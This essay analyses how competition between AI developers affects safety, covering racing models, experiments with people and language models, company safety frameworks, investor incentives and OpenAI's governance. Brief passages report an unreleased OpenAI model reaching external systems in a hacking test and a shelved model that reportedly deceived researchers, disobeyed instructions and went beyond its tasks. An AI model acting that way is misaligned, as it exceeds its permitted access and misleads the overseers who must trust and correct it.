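Companies have more capable models internally than they release to the public. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it, and brings neither profit nor danger before then. A firm can therefore race in secret for as long as the lag between development and deployment lasts. With a lag of one year, it gains a lead of half a unit before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap, and the firm that cheated earns about 10% more than it would in a level race.

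In the example, pacing holds with a lag of up to about one year if the hazard is 6%, and up to about five years and nine months if it is 10%. A six-month lag would undo the bargain only if the hazard were between 5% and 5.5%. On these figures, secrecy looks like a fairly modest problem.

The model probably understates it. A cheat in the model can gain only half a unit a year on its rival, and its hidden capability is useless until deployed. A real company could use an unreleased model to build the next one, so its secret lead might grow much faster. The unreleased model could also be dangerous in itself. Even in the paper's model, with any lag, racing together can be an equilibrium at every level of hazard, under the looser definition the paper uses for this case.

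Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Published records of training progress might serve the same purpose. But in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on studies of arms control to describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they expose its secrets. Companies would face a similar trade-off, since an evaluator who can tell how fast a company is advancing may also learn how it is doing so.

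*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, gives another reason not to expect too much of transparency. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. With the profit rates used above and a hazard that rises with capability, the firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reached 10% a year. But even if they could see each other perfectly, they would continue until it reached 30%. A firm that had stopped for good could no longer threaten to race, so its rival would continue as long as the rival's own profit growth outweighed the hazard. The two papers place the danger differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a pause either side can end may be easier to sustain than a permanent one.

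If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they may keep racing until disaster. Faster detection prevents this, but it tempts each firm to let the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about whether the rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. Firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster, while two rational firms with a great deal of trust very probably stop. At levels of trust in between, faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

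### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leads to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are each about to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost *I*, and with probability π the system is safe and brings a prize *V*. Otherwise each player loses *D*, whoever deployed. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

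- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The payoffs from leading and following include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever π*V*, the chance of safety times the prize, is greater than the cost *I*. Suppose the prize is 20, the cost is 10 and the chance of safety is 80%. If a catastrophe takes 100 from each player's payoff, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. If it takes 1,000, they expect −194 and −200. Leading is better by 6 in each case, although both players would have been better off if nobody had deployed. Cases like this make up the "suicide region", which gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse.

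The result depends on leaving out the possibility that both players wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose instead that both players waited until the chance of safety reached 90%, and that each was then equally likely to lead. Each player's expected payoff would rise from −17 to −6 with a loss of 100, and from −197 to −96 with a loss of 1,000. A larger catastrophe therefore gives two players who can still wait a much stronger reason to do so, even though it makes no difference to a player who is sure that someone is about to deploy.

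Tan acknowledges this difference. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the choice before a race begins. By Tan's summary, it finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a developer can still influence what its rivals do. If it can't, Tan's reasoning is hard to fault. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers in January suggest that at least two leaders would respond to what their rivals did, though an answer on a conference stage commits them to little.

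*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an objection that applies to any bargain resting on retaliation. A country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a developer cannot build a superintelligence in reply once its rival has one. This is a serious problem because the threat that keeps firms pacing works only if a cheat's lead grows slowly enough for the other side to respond. The threat would not be needed in a stag hunt, but the race is a stag hunt only if both sides believe that the risk is high.

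Each rival must also trust the other to hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, who write about states, the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. It accepts a 10% chance of losing control because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build a superintelligence.

Confidence in its own safety work makes it even harder for a developer to hold back. In Tan's model, a player that thinks its system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, called the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. If that difference is five percentage points, the premium is 5 when *D* is 100 and 50 when *D* is 1,000. So the worse such a developer expects a catastrophe to be, the more it wants to lead. Two rivals can both have this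 incentive, because each can believe that it is the safer one.

Tan also expects monitoring to calm a race early on but trigger a sprint near the end, when a player that is behind can see it is about to lose.

### What people did in a paid race

These models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338.

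Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

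The rules give the three groups very different incentives. The table shows one player's expected points in a race of average length, nine rounds, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

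At 10%, unsafe play was better. At 60% and 90%, the game would have been a stag hunt if the two players could choose only once. But they could choose again every round, so they were strongly tempted to cheat a little. Even at 90%, a player who made one unsafe move against an entirely safe rival would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, the share of unsafe play was 56.4% at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

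The researchers added the 10% group after behaviour differed from their predictions. Its unsafe share was 64.0%, which was significantly higher in a direct comparison of the groups, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% group, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The paper's title comes from exploratory findings, which are better for suggesting ideas than for confirming them. The clearest is that people tended to match their rivals. In the main regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The regression planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline. Its estimate was less than half that of the fullest main regression and narrowly missed statistical significance.

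The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had played safe in a round, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was only just significant, and only when the analysis included each player's first choice. When a player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. These results are too weak to establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

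### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the unsafe share ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people.

People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model also responded to the risk far more sharply than people did, playing unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

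These numbers do not measure how cautious the models are. In a separate comprehension check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference.

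Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, so unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is weak evidence against the theoretical finding that crowded races are more dangerous.

### How far a paid game can stand for a company

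In the human experiment, only the player who took a risk bore the danger. A developer's mistakes can hurt everyone, so a developer has less private reason to be careful than the players had. But two developers facing the same catastrophe share an interest in avoiding it. The players didn't, because one player's setback did not harm the other. The game therefore can't test the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

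Players also knew far more about each other than companies do. After every round they saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk, so they could match an unsafe move without guessing. A company that only suspects a rival of cutting corners might do nothing, or might assume the worst. But players could not talk to each other, whereas a 2023 essay in Time argued that real developers can talk, make commitments and watch whether others keep them.

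The stakes were small, with £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. Participants decided alone within two minutes, with no board, safety team or customers to answer to. These groups might restrain a company or push it harder, depending on what they want.

A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show how much competition increased unsafe play, because no group developed alone or competed for a smaller prize. Only the maximum risk varied. Some participants may have chosen the unsafe option simply because it paid more in every round.

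## What competition has done to safety practice

In theory, developers in a race take less care than they would like to. This is hard to check at real companies because every frontier developer has close rivals, so nobody can compare its conduct with how it would behave without them. Two economists have made this kind of comparison in structural biology, where scientists race to publish and everyone's work is graded in a public archive.

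### What racing did to protein research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams tend to keep their progress secret. Taking longer usually produces a more accurate structure, but it also gives rivals more time to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) reasoned that the most important proteins would attract the most competitors, so scientists would rush and do their worst work on those proteins.

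The archive, the Protein Data Bank, runs the same checks on every structure, so scientists cannot make their own results look better than they are. Hill and Stein built an index of quality from three of its measures: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists had set aside, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. To judge a protein's importance without hindsight, they predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only what scientists knew before anyone had solved it. They did this for the first published structure of each of 20,434 proteins.

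They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were over 60% more likely to have two teams racing for them. Scientists also finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the median to about the 24th percentile of quality.

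Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For a better test, they compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible and care much less about being first. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the groups' quality would drop as steeply on important proteins as other scientists' does, but it dropped less than half as steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, and consider it a conservative estimate because the structural-genomics groups may compete a little too.

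They also used the fact that researchers race each other more often over human proteins than over those of other species, and ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Half imagined a project that another team was very likely working on, and the other half imagined one that probably had no competitor.

| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important proteins against unimportant ones | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
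| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins against others | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: a rival is likely against unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

In the survey, scientists who expected a rival planned to spend a third less time but to skip very few checks. The survey asked whether they would do each check, not how thoroughly, so they may have expected to do the same checks faster. Plans to do the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by between 5% and 10%. When Hill and Stein put the same questions to more than 8,000 researchers in other sciences, competition shortened projects in every field and lowered planned quality in nearly all of them.

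They expect similar results wherever researchers agree on which projects are valuable, losing is a serious setback, and extra time reliably improves the work. AI developers clearly agree that more capable models are valuable, and they behave as though losing would be a serious setback. It is less certain that another month of testing makes a model much safer.

In structural biology, later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair an AI catastrophe this way. AI developers' shortcuts are also harder to see, because no archive grades AI models for safety as reliably as the Protein Data Bank grades structures. The study is good evidence that competition can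 make skilled people less careful, but its estimates do not measure how much less careful AI developers have become.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing kinds of severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new ways to cause severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

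The same update added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

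The argument for the clause is sensible. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a second model with weaker protection may add little danger. But the clause also means one company's carelessness can lead another to loosen its rules. And OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

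Such a clause probably does little to encourage caution, because a rival that releases a dangerous model without safeguards is unlikely to care much whether OpenAI relaxes its own. In theory, though, it could make rivals more careful, as the threat of retaliation does between Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

This clause exists because of competition, since a developer without competitors would have no use for it. But it only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards under certain conditions, and adopting it did not weaken any of them.

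Other changes in the update are harder to connect to rivals. According to Fortune, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of its models' potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made them voluntary. OpenAI said that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. It had also decided to focus the framework on harms that were measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Those criteria might have excluded persuasion even if OpenAI had faced no rivals.

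### Shorter tests

The Decoder, a technology news site, noted in its article on the new framework that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since the release of GPT-4. The models predict this kind of corner-cutting. OpenAI's announcement suggests a different reason. The company said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up, while experts still did slower "deep dives".

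A shorter review can be as good as a longer one. Computers can run some tests much faster than people, and a small update to a familiar model may need less scrutiny than a new model. Time can be a poor measure of care in other fields too. The structural-genomics groups finished their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists, partly because they seldom wrote papers, and still did better work on important proteins.

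In its explanation, OpenAI nonetheless takes the frequent releases for granted and fits the testing around them. The company chose that schedule, and staying ahead of Google and Anthropic is an obvious reason for it, although a company without rivals would also want to sell improvements as soon as it had them. Judging whether the shorter reviews did any harm would require knowing what they missed that longer ones would have caught, which their length doesn't show.

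### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to how dangerous its models became. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

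Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and stronger models were available before such studies ended. Second, the political climate had shifted towards economic growth and competitiveness, and the US government had done little about AI safety. Third, some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report's description of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

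Competition is not on that list, but Anthropic acknowledged that it played a part in the decision. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by the news site Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

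If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, its tests would still have been ambiguous, the government would still have done little, and the best security would still have been out of reach. Anthropic might have had to pause for a long time and would have lost revenue, but its customers could not have switched to a better model, and it could not have argued that a pause would let less careful companies set the pace. So the three reasons explain why Anthropic might have had trouble keeping its promise, but competition does more to explain why it gave up the pause instead of accepting one. Competition may not be the whole explanation, because investors might have objected to a long pause even without a rival.

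It is unclear whether one company pausing alone would make the world less safe, as Anthropic suggested it could. In Gan's model, risk fell when one developer nearly halted, but all the developers in the model are equally careful, so it cannot represent a careful company pausing while careless ones continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified by blaming competitive pressure, but was not wrong. He added that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that nobody should rely on such commitments from any AI company.

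The new policy is stricter in some ways. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, let outside experts review it with few or no passages removed. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's safety work, but the company no longer promises to stop development. By July 2026, after four more revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and both companies' safety rules now address what their rivals do.

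### Models that companies held back

OpenAI's framework also slowed the company down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework required this because Critical models need protection during development.

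Eleven days later OpenAI went further. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), and began to rewrite the framework. Its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), which is a serious burden for a company that competes for chips.

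The accident is the simplest explanation for these steps, because it gave OpenAI better evidence of what its models could do and a strong reason to avoid a repeat. The delay to Astra was also fairly short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company launched the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

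On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

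OpenAI did not release this model, so competition does not always override safety, and it may have helped to stop the release. A company that lets an AI system into its email and files will not want one that lies and exceeds its instructions, and it can buy from Anthropic or Google instead. But business customers would have less reason to worry about a model that served them well but could help a stranger make a weapon.

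OpenAI also gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind, and a company with a strong new product may be in a similar position. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision if a rival had just overtaken it.

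Anthropic restricted access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, two months after it gave up its promise to pause. Concern about misuse, or about being blamed for it, could explain turning customers away more easily than fear of falling behind could. Restricting a model may also advertise how powerful it is, so Anthropic may have gained something from the decision.

A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers, so a delayed release is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release. These safeguards should reduce the danger from unreleased models, but they don't limit how fast the company develops them.

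### Do good practices spread?

Anthropic hoped its first Responsible Scaling Policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. By its own account, this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Some other companies now have similar ones.

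The timing fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't show that the other companies copied it. Three developers building similar models were likely to discover similar dangers, and all three had reason to show governments that they could manage them. Anthropic also has an interest in believing that its example matters, since that belief helps justify taking part in the race.

The case that it has influenced the law is somewhat better. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Once the law requires a practice, further companies adopting it is no longer evidence of a race to the top, but a company that showed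 the practice was workable may have made the law easier to pass.

These practices probably spread in part because companies could adopt them without giving up much. Anthropic found that it could run its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost, and a company can publish a framework without delaying a product. A long pause would cost far more, and Anthropic found no way to make others share that cost. Leading by example may work well for cheap, visible precautions but badly for those that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

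Letting in outside assessors, as OpenAI has decided to do, is a more demanding practice. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors will have secure access on site, discussions with employees and a process for settling disputes. OpenAI may want to look at least as open as Anthropic, which had provided for outside reviews in February, but the August accident also gave it a good reason of its own to seek outside help.

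Bad examples can spread too. Mowshowitz summarises a worry among Anthropic's critics that other companies will see no reason to promise a pause if the company best known for safety cannot keep its own promise. Similarly, structural biologists once had a good norm that removed the need to rush. In the field's early days, after a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the work. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, scientists stopped respecting the norm and became secretive.

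### How much competition explains

Competition has most clearly affected what companies promise to do if safety falls behind. OpenAI's clause would make no sense without rivals, and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is hard to explain fully without them. Companies have reasons to blame their competitors, since that sounds better than admitting they want more revenue. But in Anthropic's case the explanation is believable, because a pause would have set it back more with rivals close behind.

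There is much less evidence that competition has made companies reduce their actual safeguards. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and has continued to improve them. OpenAI accepted expensive monitoring and gave up a release. The reports of shorter testing suggest that some safeguards have been reduced, but automation could account for some of the time saved.

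However, stronger safeguards do not show that competition is harmless, because models became more dangerous over the same period and companies needed stronger protection just to keep the risk where it was. The effect of competition depends on how much more companies would have done without rivals, but no frontier developer is free enough from competition to serve as a comparison, as the structural-genomics groups did for Hill and Stein. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing how the same company tests its models when a rival is about to launch and when none is. For this, companies would have to publish when each test began and ended, which problems it found, and which of those they left unfixed at release.

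## How investors, shares and corporate form bear on safety decisions

Anthropic has investors to answer to because training frontier models costs more than donors will give or a young company can earn. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in funding at its launch, but donors gave only about $130 million of it, by OpenAI's own later count. Developers therefore sell stakes to investors, and what investors will pay depends on how fast they expect the company to grow.

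### What a delay costs

Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.8 billion and kept 11% as adjusted operating profit, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by Mowshowitz. At that quarter's rate, investors were paying about 26 times annual revenue and more than 200 times annual operating profit, so nearly all of the price rests on profits Anthropic has yet to make.

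Suppose a safety problem delayed all those profits by three months. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company's value should fall by 2.4%, or about $41 billion, which is about 22 times Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter. If investors also concluded that the company had permanently lost 5% of its business to a rival, the fall would be about three times as large.

Anthropic has also told investors where it expects its growth to come from. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Gan's model covers much the same period of development, and in that model haste was very dangerous. An investor who bought shares because of this plan is unlikely to welcome a proposal to carry it out slowly.

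A delay would not bankrupt Anthropic, though. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after costs from its $81 billion public offering, a $26 billion private sale and the banks' option on extra shares. Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion. Together, these sums would cover the roughly $70 billion of commitments due within a year more than three times over. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion, although The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burned billions. Its finances will come under strain later if revenue doesn't keep up with its longer-term commitments.

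Anthropic also receives some of the money sooner if it expands faster. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid half at the listing, and Anthropic must reach further milestones to get the rest. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts to pressure Anthropic. But if Anthropic slowed down, it would disappoint its suppliers, lenders and shareholders at once, some of which are the same companies.

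The share price also affects employees, who take much of their pay in shares. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock fell by about 8%. This wiped out roughly $150 billion of market value, more than the offering had raised. The company lost no cash, because investors were trading with each other, but employees' shares were immediately worth less. A lasting fall would make employees poorer and easier for a rival to hire. The founders have even more at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so the 2.4% fall in the example would cost each of them about $550 million on paper.

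Investors do not necessarily punish every delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and by November it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors may have cared little because a newer model was close behind, or they may have been glad to avoid an accident. A pause of a year or more, with no replacement expected soon, would test investors much more, and no frontier developer has tried one.

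### What the owners cannot lose

Shareholders normally risk only the money they have put in. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims cannot make its shareholders cover the rest. This rule, limited liability, lets people invest in a business without monitoring it closely, and it is one reason large companies exist. It also means that owners keep all of a gain but bear only part of a very large loss.

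A hypothetical developer worth $1.75 trillion can gain $50 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The owners can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss from the added risk is at most 1% of $1.75 trillion, or $17.5 billion.

| | The owners | Society as a whole |
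|---|---|---|
| Gain from an early release | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss | At most $17.5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Result | A gain of at least $32.5 billion | A loss of $950 billion |
| Largest added risk worth taking | About 2.9 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |

The early release looks like a good bet to the owners, and would even at almost three times the risk. The second column leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner, but that benefit would have to be worth $950 billion to change the result. Stricter liability law could narrow the gap but not close it, because no court can collect $100 trillion.

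The example leaves out shareholders' other investments and their physical safety. An investor with $1 million spread across the world's markets might have $20,000 of it in the developer. The early release would raise the value of that holding by about $570. If the disaster destroyed the developer and a fifth of everything else in the portfolio, a one-point increase in its probability would cost the investor about $2,160 on average, so this investor should want the company to wait. Limited liability also wouldn't protect shareholders from a disaster that killed everyone.

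The owners with the most reason to hurry are usually founders and staff, because most of their wealth is in one company. Investors who spread their money across many companies have better reasons for caution, but each has too little at stake to study a developer's safety tests, and at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. CNAS recommends that governments require AI companies to disclose more, partly so that investors who want safety can act on the information.

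### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI tried to limit this temptation when it took outside money. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. Most directors could not hold a stake in the business. The board alone would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover.

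A cap makes investors more cautious only when they are close to it. Suppose someone invested $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion. If the stake is worth $900 million, a gamble with an even chance of $3 billion or nothing has an expected value of $1.5 billion without the cap but only $500 million with it. A capped investor would therefore refuse. If the stake is worth $100 million and the gamble offers an even chance of $300 million or nothing, the cap makes no difference. For most of OpenAI's history, its investors were far below their caps.

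The cap therefore left most of the work to the board. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The non-profit had six directors, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Nobody seriously disputed that the four directors were entitled to dismiss him.

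After OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and Brockman, and then to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him, also signed. Altman returned after four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

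Employees had been about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that deal in doubt, which gave them a direct financial reason to want Altman back. But the letter doesn't show how many people signed for that reason. Many admired Altman, many feared for the company, and the board had given them almost no explanation. The letter accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement, which an employee with no stake could sincerely have believed.

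Microsoft's offer probably weakened the board's position more than the equity did. It meant that employees who resigned could carry on together at a company that already had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's existing models, instead of scattering or raising money for a new company. The letter also complained that the directors had said allowing OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The directors may even have been right about a charity's duties, but the same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have stopped them. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they would have had very little left to control without the staff, chips and investors, which they had no power to keep.

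An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, so investors did not overrule a safety decision. The directors also made mistakes unrelated to corporate form, and might have done better if they had given detailed reasons and prepared the staff and Microsoft before acting. Still, a board with a strong case that a model was dangerous would have faced the same employees and the same offer from Microsoft.

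### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's next structure gave investors more of what they wanted by replacing their capped stakes with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on everything above the cap for its 26% holding. The old arrangement would have benefited it most if OpenAI became enormously successful, but it now also gains from ordinary growth, like any other large shareholder, and has more to lose from a delay.

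The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and companies in their states, attached conditions before letting the change go ahead. One confirmed the Foundation's power over the company's board. Two others bear directly on safety:

- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- When directors of the company decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

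The power to stop a single release may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 the board had to risk the whole company to use its main power, which was dismissal. A committee that holds back one model asks employees to accept only a delay, and few of them would leave over that. But if the committee is unwilling to act, the final decision rests with the chief executive or someone he designates.

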